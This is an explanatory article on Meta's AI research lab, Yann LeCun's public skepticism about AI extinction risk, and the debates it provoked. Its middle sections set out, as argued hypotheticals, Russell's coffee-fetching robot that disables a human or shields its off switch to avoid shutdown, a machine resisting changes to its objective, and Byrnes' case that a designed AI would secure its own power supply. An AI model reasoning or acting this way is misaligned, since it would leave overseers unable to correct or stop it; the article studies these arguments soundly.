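# Meta's skepticism about AI extinction risk under Yann LeCun, and what became of it after 2025

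## Meta's AI lab, its chief scientist and the idea of imprinting

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has run an artificial intelligence (AI) research lab since 2013, when the company was still called Facebook. The French-American computer scientist Yann LeCun founded the lab, directed it for its first years and then served as the company's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Over that time he became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Meta published much of its research and gave away many of its AI models, and it came to defend that openness partly by arguing that fears of catastrophe were misplaced.

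In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, put all of the company's AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), led by a new hire, Alexandr Wang. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. LeCun announced his departure five months later, which raises the question of how much the company's attitude to AI risk had depended on him.

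### Existential risk and the three prizewinners

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Such a loss would occur if people survived but could never again correct, stop or direct the AI systems that ran the world. Disinformation, hate speech and faulty automated decisions can be serious, but they fall outside the definition. Risk skepticism is the view that existential risk is negligible, or too remote to guide policy now, and LeCun is the most prominent scientist who holds it. A risk skeptic can still worry a good deal about those other harms.

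The view carried weight partly because of LeCun's standing in the field. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. In deep learning, a program made of many layers of simple units adjusts the connections between them as it trains on data. Nearly all of today's AI uses this method. The three were close colleagues. LeCun had spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s, and he and Bengio founded one of the field's main conferences in 2013.

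They disagreed about where their invention was heading. Hinton and Bengio came to fear that people might lose control of AI more intelligent than themselves. LeCun called existential fears "preposterous" and likened them to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. In the interview, he said Hinton thinks more highly than LeCun does of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and is more hopeful that they will lead to human-level AI. This, LeCun said, is why Hinton realised "all of a sudden" that superintelligent machines were something to worry about. LeCun sees LLMs as an off-ramp from the highway to intelligent machines, so he considers the alarm premature.

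LeCun also disagreed with what he described as Hinton's assumption that a more intelligent entity will want to take over. He saw no connection between intelligence and the wish to dominate, and said that this wish evolved in social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, he said, are smart but do not have it. He added that Hinton and Bengio could not imagine how to make very intelligent systems safe, whereas he believed that engineers could build in objectives that the systems could not violate.

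This is LeCun's side of the quarrel, and Bengio barely appears in it. It is good evidence of what LeCun thought the disagreement was about, but much weaker evidence of what motivated the other two. LeCun told TIME that making superintelligence safe was a complicated engineering problem that researchers had not even begun to solve, because nobody yet had a good design for such a system. He did not think that superintelligence was impossible, or that it would be safe however people built it.

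### LeCun's posts and the heads of FAIR

Zuckerberg personally recruited LeCun and, according to Quartz, offered him a blank check to build the world's best AI research lab. Smith (2025) writes in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that LeCun joined in December 2013 as founding director of Facebook AI Research (FAIR). The lab later changed its name to Fundamental AI Research, keeping the initials. By the start of 2018 it had six sites and about a hundred staff.

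At that point LeCun stopped running the lab. Facebook made him chief AI scientist and hired Jérôme Pesenti, who had led an AI start-up and before that worked at IBM, as vice-president for AI. Pesenti took charge of FAIR and the separate group that built AI into Facebook's products, and LeCun now reported to him. Quartz described Pesenti as LeCun's successor as head of the research organisation. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* disputed that, saying that Pesenti's post was new, that he did not replace LeCun as director of FAIR, and that the lab's management had changed some months earlier. The biography on Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* page supports the earlier date, since it gives 2017 as the end of his directorship. By all of these accounts, LeCun no longer managed the lab from 2018 onwards.

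LeCun kept control of the lab's research direction. Reports of the time disagree on whether he also kept the job of speaking for Facebook on AI. Quartz listed "AI evangelist" among the duties he was happy to hand over, while Analytics India Magazine listed external evangelism among the duties of his new post. His later conduct fits the magazine's version better, because he kept arguing in public, especially about AI risk, for as long as he stayed. For seven of his twelve years at the company, he had authority over few people, and his influence came from his scientific judgement, his reputation and a great deal of talking.

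Pesenti left in June 2022, during a reorganisation that distributed Meta's AI teams among its product groups. TweakTown reported that the research team, including LeCun, moved into Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality hardware division. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal who had joined the lab in 2017, began directing it in 2023. Fortune (2025) called her the face of Meta's "open-source" approach to AI. She announced her resignation in early April 2025 and left at the end of May.

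Robert Fergus succeeded her. He had helped LeCun found FAIR, worked there for about six years and then spent five at Google DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. He still led the lab after Meta divided MSL into four teams later that year, so one of its founders was running it when LeCun left the company.

LeCun kept his title through the upheaval of 2025, but its scope narrowed. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a researcher hired from OpenAI the month before, chief scientist of the new superintelligence group (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR but now reported to Wang instead of Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox. On 19 November 2025 he confirmed on Facebook that he would leave at the end of the year to start his own company. Sriram of Reuters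 quoted him calling the creation of FAIR "my proudest non-technical accomplishment".

Dawn Song, an AI security specialist from the University of California, Berkeley, joined MSL in June 2026 as vice-president of AI research. She said she came to help shape Meta's work on AI safety and security, which is a different job from directing FAIR, and she brought many members of her safety start-up, Virtue AI, with her. The headline of Chow (2026), *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, can make her sound like LeCun's successor.

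### Open research and open weights

FAIR was known for openness, a word that covers two practices with different consequences. The first, open research, means publishing papers, code and data for anyone to use. LeCun promoted it from the start, and its best-known product at FAIR is PyTorch, a free software toolkit that researchers everywhere now use to build neural networks. Someone who reads an open paper learns how to make a model but still needs the computers, data and skilled staff to train it.

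Open weights remove that obstacle. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the program makes a prediction, measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it, repeating this many millions of times. A company that releases the weights gives away the result of this training. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model privately and train it further, which can remove the refusals that the developer put in. The developer cannot recall the file once copies are in circulation.

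A laboratory can describe a model fully in a paper but keep the weights private, or release the weights but say little about the training data. Meta and much of the press call both practices "open source", a term that in ordinary software means anyone may read and alter the code. Llama, the family of LLMs that Meta began to release in 2023, is mainly an example of open weights.

TIME's interviewer told LeCun that a Stanford researcher had compared Meta's releases of open models to leaving a grenade within everyone's reach in a grocery store. LeCun answered that open models had been available for several years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or designed pathogens that critics predicted. He said society had accepted the printing press despite its abuses because the benefits were so much larger. But he granted that "the trade-off is not a trade-off" for people who believe the risks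 are existential.

That concession shows how much the argument for open weights depends on skepticism about risk. Weighing benefits against harms makes sense if society can absorb the harms and learn from them, but not if a single release might do irreversible damage on the largest scale. Publishing papers and toolkits in 2013 did not require assuming that harms would be recoverable, since hardly anyone then thought image classifiers endangered humanity. Meta could therefore have kept publishing openly for years without any firm view about extinction, so its openness is not by itself evidence of such a view.

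### Who controls Meta

LeCun founded a research unit. Zuckerberg founded the company around it, nine years earlier, and he still controls it.

Zuckerberg controls Meta through its two classes of share. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and he owns nearly all of Class B. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an international network of investors, puts his holding at roughly 13% of the company and his voting power at 61%, so all the other shareholders together cannot outvote him. If 13 of every 100 shares are his Class B shares and the other 87 are Class A, he has 130 of 217 votes, or about 60%. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, describes him as founder, chairman, chief executive and "largest and controlling shareholder".

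At Meta's 2026 shareholder meeting, a proposal aimed at the two-class share structure won 26.5% of the vote. The newsletter writer corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, excluded Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes and found that the proposal would have won 85.2%. John Elkann, a director re-elected with 82.7%, would have received 44.6%. The calculation assumes that Zuckerberg cast every vote as the board recommended, which is likely. Even so, a decision at Meta probably could not stand for long against his wishes, because the company's executive officers serve at the discretion of a board whose members depend on his votes.

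LeCun never had comparable power. He could set the direction of research at FAIR and argue for a policy on releases, but Zuckerberg could overrule him.

### Imprinting

LeCun may have had the kind of influence on Meta's AI lab that scholars of organisations call imprinting, the lasting effect of people or conditions present in an organisation's formative period, after they are gone. The word comes from biology, where it describes how a newly hatched bird attaches itself to whatever it sees in its first hours. In organisations, imprinting usually works through hiring, departures and written routines. Founders hire people who think as they do, and those people later hire others. Staff who dislike the prevailing outlook leave, which strengthens it, but it weakens when the founder's own recruits leave. Written routines, such as a rule on publication or a checklist for releasing a model, can outlast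 the people who wrote them because employees can follow them without sharing the beliefs behind them.

Imprinting can also happen at the level of a single job. The first person to hold a post often sets what colleagues expect of later holders, an effect known as a position imprint. LeCun was the first director of FAIR and also Meta's first chief AI scientist, and he used the second post as a platform for public argument. It is unclear whether a later chief scientist would feel bound to do the same.

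An imprint is hard to identify at Meta because Zuckerberg, the founder who holds the votes, never left. When a founder leaves and the organisation goes on behaving as he taught it to, an observer has fair grounds to suspect an imprint. If Meta still treated extinction as a remote worry in 2026, the reason might be LeCun's long influence, but it might equally be that Zuckerberg had thought so all along. Quartz quotes a 2016 post in which Zuckerberg wrote that "we should not be afraid of AI", but LeCun had by then worked for him for more than two years, so the post doesn't show who influenced whom. A reversal would be just as hard to interpret, since Zuckerberg could discard an outlook that most of FAIR still held.

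A company that gives its models away also has a business reason to welcome the view that doing so is safe, whoever first expressed it. LeCun told TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent", though he said that the motives he saw inside the company were not the ones outsiders imagined. How much of his skepticism about AI risk remained at Meta after he left, and did what remained reflect his influence, Zuckerberg's own view or a business position?

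## 2013–2022: an open lab and early dismissals of AI fears

Facebook had begun work on AI before it hired LeCun. Zuckerberg said in October 2013 that a working group had started that September, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facebook names NYU scientist to lead centre for artificial intelligence*. In an interview with New York University's Center for Data Science, which he had founded, LeCun said the company then called him and Bengio for advice on deep learning. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked LeCun if he would like to join. LeCun replied that he was happy at the university and did not want to leave New York, and he suggested other people. When Zuckerberg called, LeCun gave him the same answer.

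They agreed on terms when LeCun visited California. He would keep his professorship part-time, along with his students and research group, and run the new lab from New York, where Facebook's office was just up the street from the university. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) quotes the announcement LeCun posted on 9 December.

LeCun did not mention open publication as a condition in that interview. It may still have been part of the agreement, since he remained a professor supervising doctoral students and could hardly have worked in secret. Within three years, open publication was a rule of the lab.

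### How openness became routine

LeCun said of publication at FAIR, "It's not just a possibility, it's a requirement," while speaking to an audience in London, apparently in late 2016. He reasoned that scientists build careers on their intellectual influence, so an employer who forbids them to discuss their work ruins those careers (Shead, *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds might…*).

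He gave a second reason for publishing research a decade later, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He said that researchers use better methods when they expect outside experts to check their papers, and that managers who cannot judge long-term research themselves can watch which papers win citations and prizes. LeCun accepted that a company would keep quiet about work close to a product, and that a government or firm could set a higher bar for publication on safety grounds, though he objected to the higher bar because secrecy slows research. He had modelled FAIR on Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory where he had worked earlier, and summed up its method as hiring the best people and getting out of their way.

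For the lab's fifth anniversary, in December 2018, Facebook described a practice of publishing "early and often" and of releasing code, data sets and tools "where possible", which left the company some discretion. One of the tools, fastText, sorts text into categories. It was by then available in 157 languages, while Facebook used it on its own services in 19.

Facebook also made LeCun's private arrangement with his university a standard contract, called dual affiliation, under which professors divide the week between FAIR and a campus and go on teaching. In a post announcing new academic hires, Facebook (2018) listed Fergus at New York University, Pineau at McGill and others in Atlanta, Montreal, London and Tel Aviv. LeCun spent 80% of his time at the company, and Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers on such terms, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018).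 The company gave millions of dollars to the universities it hired from, and in Paris it raised the number of doctoral students it supported from 15 to 40. Critics complained of a brain drain. LeCun replied that Facebook took only a very small number of people, GeekWire reported.

These contracts probably did more than any statement of principle to keep the lab open. A researcher with doctoral students at McGill needs to publish, whatever the current management thinks. LeCun saw the openness as something he had brought with him. In a later post about a Google job he had not taken, quoted by Entrepreneur, he wrote that he might have made that company's research culture "a bit more open".

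It is harder to say how much openness helped FAIR recruit. In Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Pineau said that openness, responsibility and excellence first drew her to the lab. She also recalled that Zuckerberg had gone in person to NeurIPS, the field's main conference, to persuade researchers to join. Shead quotes Richard Zemel, a Toronto computer scientist, calling Apple "off the scale in terms of secrecy", but Apple had still hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a leading deep-learning researcher, to direct its AI research. Facebook also offered enormous amounts of data and computing power, and relief from applying for grants. All of this testimony comes from people who had reason to praise the arrangement or criticise a rival, and none of it shows how much openness mattered compared with computing power.

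### What Facebook gained from PyTorch

PyTorch is a clearer example of what the company got back. Before FAIR existed, researchers shared Torch, a free toolkit for building neural networks. FAIR released additions to Torch in 2015, and in 2016 a handful of its researchers began work on a successor, PyTorch. PyTorch developers recall that people from the Torch community built it together, with much of the money and staff coming from Facebook and individual contributors from the chipmaker Nvidia, Twitter and elsewhere. Facebook announced PyTorch at the beginning of 2017.

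According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022), by September 2022 some 2,400 people had contributed to PyTorch, developers had built more than 150,000 projects on it, and more than 80% of researchers who submitted work to the major machine-learning conferences used it. With that announcement, Meta handed the project to a non-profit foundation whose board included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Meta had assigned hundreds of engineers to the software and kept it as the main framework for its own research and products.

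Giving PyTorch away made sense because Facebook used software tools rather than selling them. When an outsider fixed a fault or made PyTorch run faster on a new chip, Facebook's translation and image-recognition systems could benefit too, and a new graduate who had learned the toolkit at university could start work without retraining. Zuckerberg later made this argument himself, saying that releasing PyTorch and Open Compute, the company's shared hardware designs, had helped to bring "both innovation and scale efficiency into our own infrastructure", and that Meta's incentives were "basically aligned" with openness, The Stack reported. When the company had to decide whether to release its Llama language models in 2023, it already had years of evidence that openness benefited it.

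### LeCun's first public dismissals

LeCun's earliest remarks as a Facebook employee focused more on the timing of human-level AI than on its dangers. He told the NYU interviewer that it was "far away" and compared earlier AI researchers to drivers in fog who could not see the brick wall ahead. But he also said that a robot that trained itself would need a built-in mechanism that marked hurting people as bad. He was already assuming that engineers would choose a machine's goals, an idea he later developed into a technical case against extinction risk.

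While LeCun still directed the lab, he told the BBC that there would be no Terminator scenario because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power or self-preservation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, called this "simply and mathematically false" in Vanity Fair. The two argued about it again in 2019.

Press coverage irritated LeCun as much as the argument did. In October 2017 he complained of the "complete misrepresentation" of AI research, though he was glad that fewer articles carried a picture of the Terminator. He gave no examples, but The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* linked his complaint to a story about a Facebook chatbot that had supposedly almost turned evil.

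The story was that FAIR had shut down a pair of chatbots in alarm because they had invented a language that humans could not understand. FAIR did end the project in 2017, and the programs had drifted into unintelligible exchanges. According to a Wikipedia user's draft article, which is thin evidence, FAIR explained that the researchers stopped because they had met their initial goal of understanding how languages are generated, not because they were afraid. The drift need not have been sinister, since nothing keeps two programs' messages in good English if training rewards only the outcome of an exchange. The episode gave people at FAIR a reason to associate talk of runaway AI with bad journalism, but it had little to do with the more careful arguments that Russell was making.

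### Zuckerberg and Musk

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Zuckerberg thought this alarmist and invited him to dinner in Palo Alto on 19 November. LeCun, another researcher from the new lab and two other Facebook executives also came, and the hosts tried to change Musk's mind. By LeCun's account, Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, adds that Musk called LeCun a few weeks later to ask for the names of researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

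In February 2016, Zuckerberg told a trade show that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016). In an interview the same year with the German publisher Axel Springer, he called Musk's warnings "hysterical", as reported in Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI*.

The best-known exchange came in July 2017. Zuckerberg was answering questions on a live video when he read one out from a viewer who had watched Musk describe AI as his largest fear, Clifford reported. Zuckerberg replied that he was optimistic, that he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that such talk was "pretty irresponsible". He argued that panicking so early could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and AI in health care. Musk answered on Twitter two days later: "I've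 talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

The dated sources do not establish whether Zuckerberg got this view from LeCun. The first firm sign of Zuckerberg's skepticism is the dinner, which LeCun attended eleven months after his appointment. Zuckerberg had presumably held his opinion for a while before he arranged an evening to talk Musk out of his fears, but the date does not show for how long, or where he got it. LeCun had called human-level AI "far away" soon after he was hired, and Zuckerberg's trade-show remark resembles that, but Zuckerberg's complaint about lost benefits does not resemble LeCun's argument about drives.

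Zuckerberg could also have picked up the view almost anywhere in the industry. Fortune (2017) reported that John Giannandrea, then head of AI at Google, rejected the "hype" about AI's dangers and compared the systems of the day to a preschooler. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said in March 2018 that the worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. LeCun may have given Zuckerberg confidence in an opinion that was already common.

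Opinion elsewhere was less settled than Etzioni suggested. By 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, and OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found, both had groups working on AI safety. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. LeCun had also once underestimated how fast AI was advancing. In January 2016 he said that a machine able to play the board game Go at a professional level was unlikely to exist. Two weeks later DeepMind announced that its program had already beaten the European champion five games to none. Most experts had made the same mistake, but it casts some doubt on an argument that relies on dangerous AI being far off.

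### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the case at more length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which leaves the choice of goal open. They argued that animals want to survive because natural selection removed those that did not. AI systems never went through that process, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

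The article also made the argument about dominance that LeCun later repeated to TIME, citing elephants as well as orangutans. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, although males of both species sometimes fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

They dismissed the risk of an AI takeover that nobody intended, but not the risk of catastrophe in general. AI would almost certainly become a weapon, they wrote, and it might displace a large share of jobs and widen inequality. At worst, "armies of superintelligent robots" might fight a third world war, but under human command.

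The weak point is the phrase about goals. The article shows fairly convincingly that a machine will not inherit an ape's ambitions, but it does not address what a machine might do while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell asked exactly that when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* contains an edited copy of the discussion. Instrumental convergence is the idea that different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any goal.

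Russell expressed the point as a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows and the rewards. The solution is the course of action with the highest expected reward. In Russell's version, the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

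Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and q is the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever q is greater than zero, even if q is one in a million. The calculation doesn't depend on fear, hatred or ambition, so the result is the same even though the designers left them out.

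LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He said that people build cars with brakes. In the model, the designer subtracts a penalty h for harming the human. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − h, and the robot leaves the human alone as long as h is larger than q.

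He had other defences in reserve:

- The robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Its handlers can add new terms to the objective when it misbehaves.
- Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first of these holds for the coffee example but not for an open-ended order. Elliot Olds, another participant, had given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a job that is never finished.

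Zador, who was on LeCun's side, unintentionally exposed the difficulty with penalties. He argued that killing people is a risky and unnatural solution, and that a sufficiently powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The force field harms no one, so it escapes the penalty h and is again worth 1. The designer must now think of a rule against force fields, and then one against each further workaround. Richard Mallah said there were too many such caveats to write down one by one, and that commercial pressure would push companies to release systems before they had got the objective right.

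Facebook itself provided a real example. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He argued that people correct an objective when it produces bad effects. Russell thought the example proved his own case, because a company full of capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both readings are fair. Facebook did correct the objective, but only after the harm had appeared, and in a system that could not resist the change.

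Russell's remedy was to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective. He argued that a machine uncertain about what people want has reason to be cautious, and should leave alone the parts of the world whose value to people it does not know. Bengio liked this approach. In 2019 he took a position between LeCun's and Russell's, and he agreed with LeCun that the real questions were "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9% chance of getting a machine's values right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. He also worried that people might release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity, which careful engineers' safeguards would not prevent.

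Towards the end, LeCun listed what he thought everyone could accept. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them when bad effects emerge. Machines' behaviour should also be easy to train through ordinary interaction, much as adults bring up children. He said the remaining dispute was over the risk of accidentally producing a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective that was badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

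The word "somehow" leaves out the main point of disagreement, which was whether people could always rewrite a machine's objective. LeCun assumed they could because they have access to its software. But Russell's calculation about switching a robot off also applies to rewriting its objective. A robot that expects its owner to replace "fetch coffee" with something else will deliver less coffee if it permits the change, so it has the same reason to prevent it. LeCun answered that these drives would be weaker than built-in ones and that other machines could police the robot, but he demonstrated neither claim.

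They also disagreed about whether it was too early to debate the question. LeCun said no existing system was autonomous in the relevant sense, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without pursuing any objective. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that line, and its headline linked his opinion to his employer. Russell replied that nobody needed to know how a future machine would work to see that a more capable machine pursuing a fixed objective would be a problem. The preserved copy ends with Bengio's comment that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes in their objectives do more harm and leave less time to react.

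## LeCun's case against extinction risk and the replies to it

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that they were arguing too early, because nobody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine. He published such a design in 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, discussion of extinction spread from specialist forums to newspapers, and by 2024 LeCun had assembled a fairly complete case against the risk.

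LeCun made five main arguments. One was that LLMs could never reach human-level intelligence, and another was that his own AI design would be safe. The other three would apply to any powerful AI. Only the argument about LLMs included predictions that anyone could check by 2026.

### Are LLMs a dead end?

An LLM generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, basing each on all the text so far. Researchers call such a model autoregressive. It cannot go back and delete a token, and LeCun thought this made long answers hopeless.

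*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, shows all possible answers as a branching tree, with the correct ones on a small part of it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the model off that part. If errors are independent and the model never gets back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01, this probability is 0.37 for 100 tokens and below 0.01 for 500. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that fixing them would require a major redesign.

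In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun acknowledged that better training lowers e, the chance of error per token, but said it could not eliminate the problem. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows answers only about ten times as long for the same chance of being correct.

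LeCun also doubted LLMs because, he argued, most of what people and animals know never appears in writing. In the Harvard slides he compared an LLM's training data with what a child sees. An LLM of the time trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and, by LeCun's estimate that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, has taken in roughly 50 times as much data. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) had already argued that giving each possible next token a probability works for text but not for video, where a model can't list every possible next image.

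The arithmetic of the error formula is correct, but critics attacked its assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. A contributor to *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer and then revise it. The probability of error can therefore rise and then fall, which the formula does not allow.

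Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system on track goes off track with probability e, and one off track recovers with probability r. In the long run the moves in each direction must balance, so the share of steps spent off track settles at e/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that share is about 5%, however long the answer gets.

| Length in tokens | Chance of being correct if errors are permanent | Chance of being on track at the end if r = 0.2 |
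|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.95 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. A model that recovers has still made mistakes, which is acceptable only if it can correct them before it gives its final answer. Most recent systems have room to do this because they write out long working first.

An outside checker helps further. Suppose a model gets a 100-step proof right 37% of the time, and a program such as Lean, which checks proofs line by line, rejects every faulty attempt. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will include a correct proof about 99% of the time. Miranda therefore argues that the useful comparison is between LLMs with and without a verifier. Miranda also proposes a test of which error model fits better, but there are no results so far.

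The record of LLM-based systems by late 2026 does much to answer the question. In 2024 LeCun listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as calculators among the things LLMs were not good for. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. The proof was formalized in Lean a day later.

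LeCun had rated AI more generously in software, where agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's model, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Such work takes many thousands of tokens. If a system could not correct its errors, e would have to be below 0.007% for it to have a better than 50% chance of getting 10,000 tokens right.

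The error formula does not describe the systems people use, and its conclusion that long chains of reasoning must collapse is wrong. LeCun was also wrong to predict in June 2023 that developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years (Kahn 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*). He was still repeating the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

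Part of the wider claim remains open. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, to argue that making LLMs as reliable as science requires is intractable. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google who debated LeCun, took the opposite view. According to The Decoder, he compared predicting the next token to biological evolution, where a simple rule, maximising offspring, operates on a huge scale. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against a general ceiling on reliability, at least where a program can check the output, but they are weaker evidence about judgement in matters that no program can check.

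LeCun could also reply that a system that searches, uses tools and submits its work to a verifier is already part of the redesign he asked for. That is a reasonable claim to credit, but it does not help his case on risk, because if people can reach dangerous capabilities by adding such parts to an LLM, it hardly matters whether the LLM would have reached them alone.

### Intelligence without ambition

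LeCun told the Harvard audience there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain, and that this would take years to decades. But he denied that they would then want power.

LeCun added to his argument about orangutans by telling TIME that the people who want to be leaders are mostly not the most intelligent among us. He called the fear of a robot takeover "a mistaken projection of human nature on machines", again reasoning that engineers, not evolution, would give a machine its drives.

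The best reply is still instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine may seek control because control helps with some other goal. Russell had pressed this point on LeCun in 2019 with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, applied it to LeCun's own design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In the 2022 paper, LeCun gives the machine a fixed component that scores its discomfort, and suggests wiring in such things as pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity. Byrnes argues that a machine that dislikes a low battery, and expects that people might not recharge it, has a reason to arrange its own power supply. He also argues that a curious machine has a reason to prevent people from keeping it on dull work.

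LeCun's paper proposes giving robots "instinctive fears" of extreme heat and of running out of power, and predicts that machines of this type will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. The proposal is awkward for him because he and Zador had argued in 2019 that AI would have no survival instinct unless somebody gave it one.

Byrnes thinks removing those drives would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and the goal of designing a better solar cell also gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on.

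Defenders of LeCun answer the general version of this reply in the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. One quotes an analysis of an imaginary superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. Such an agent may be biased towards some choices, meaning it makes them more than one time in N when it has N options, but the probability of those choices can still be tiny. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Another commenter adds that developers do not pick a machine's goals at random.

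This is a good objection to inferring probable extinction from instrumental convergence alone. It has less force against Byrnes, who took his goals from LeCun's list rather than sampling them at random. Neither side has a way to estimate how strong a real machine's tendency to seek control would be, compared with whatever restraints its designers had built in.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun argued that engineers could build restraint into AI systems. He called his approach objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to minimise fixed objective functions, including some for safety.

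The company presented the design in February 2022, in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), and the full paper followed in June. It describes six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model predicts how that state would change if the machine took a given series of actions.
- The cost module turns any state, real or predicted, into a single number for how bad it is.
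- The actor proposes actions and looks for the series with the lowest total cost.
- Short-term memory records states and their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other five for the task at hand.

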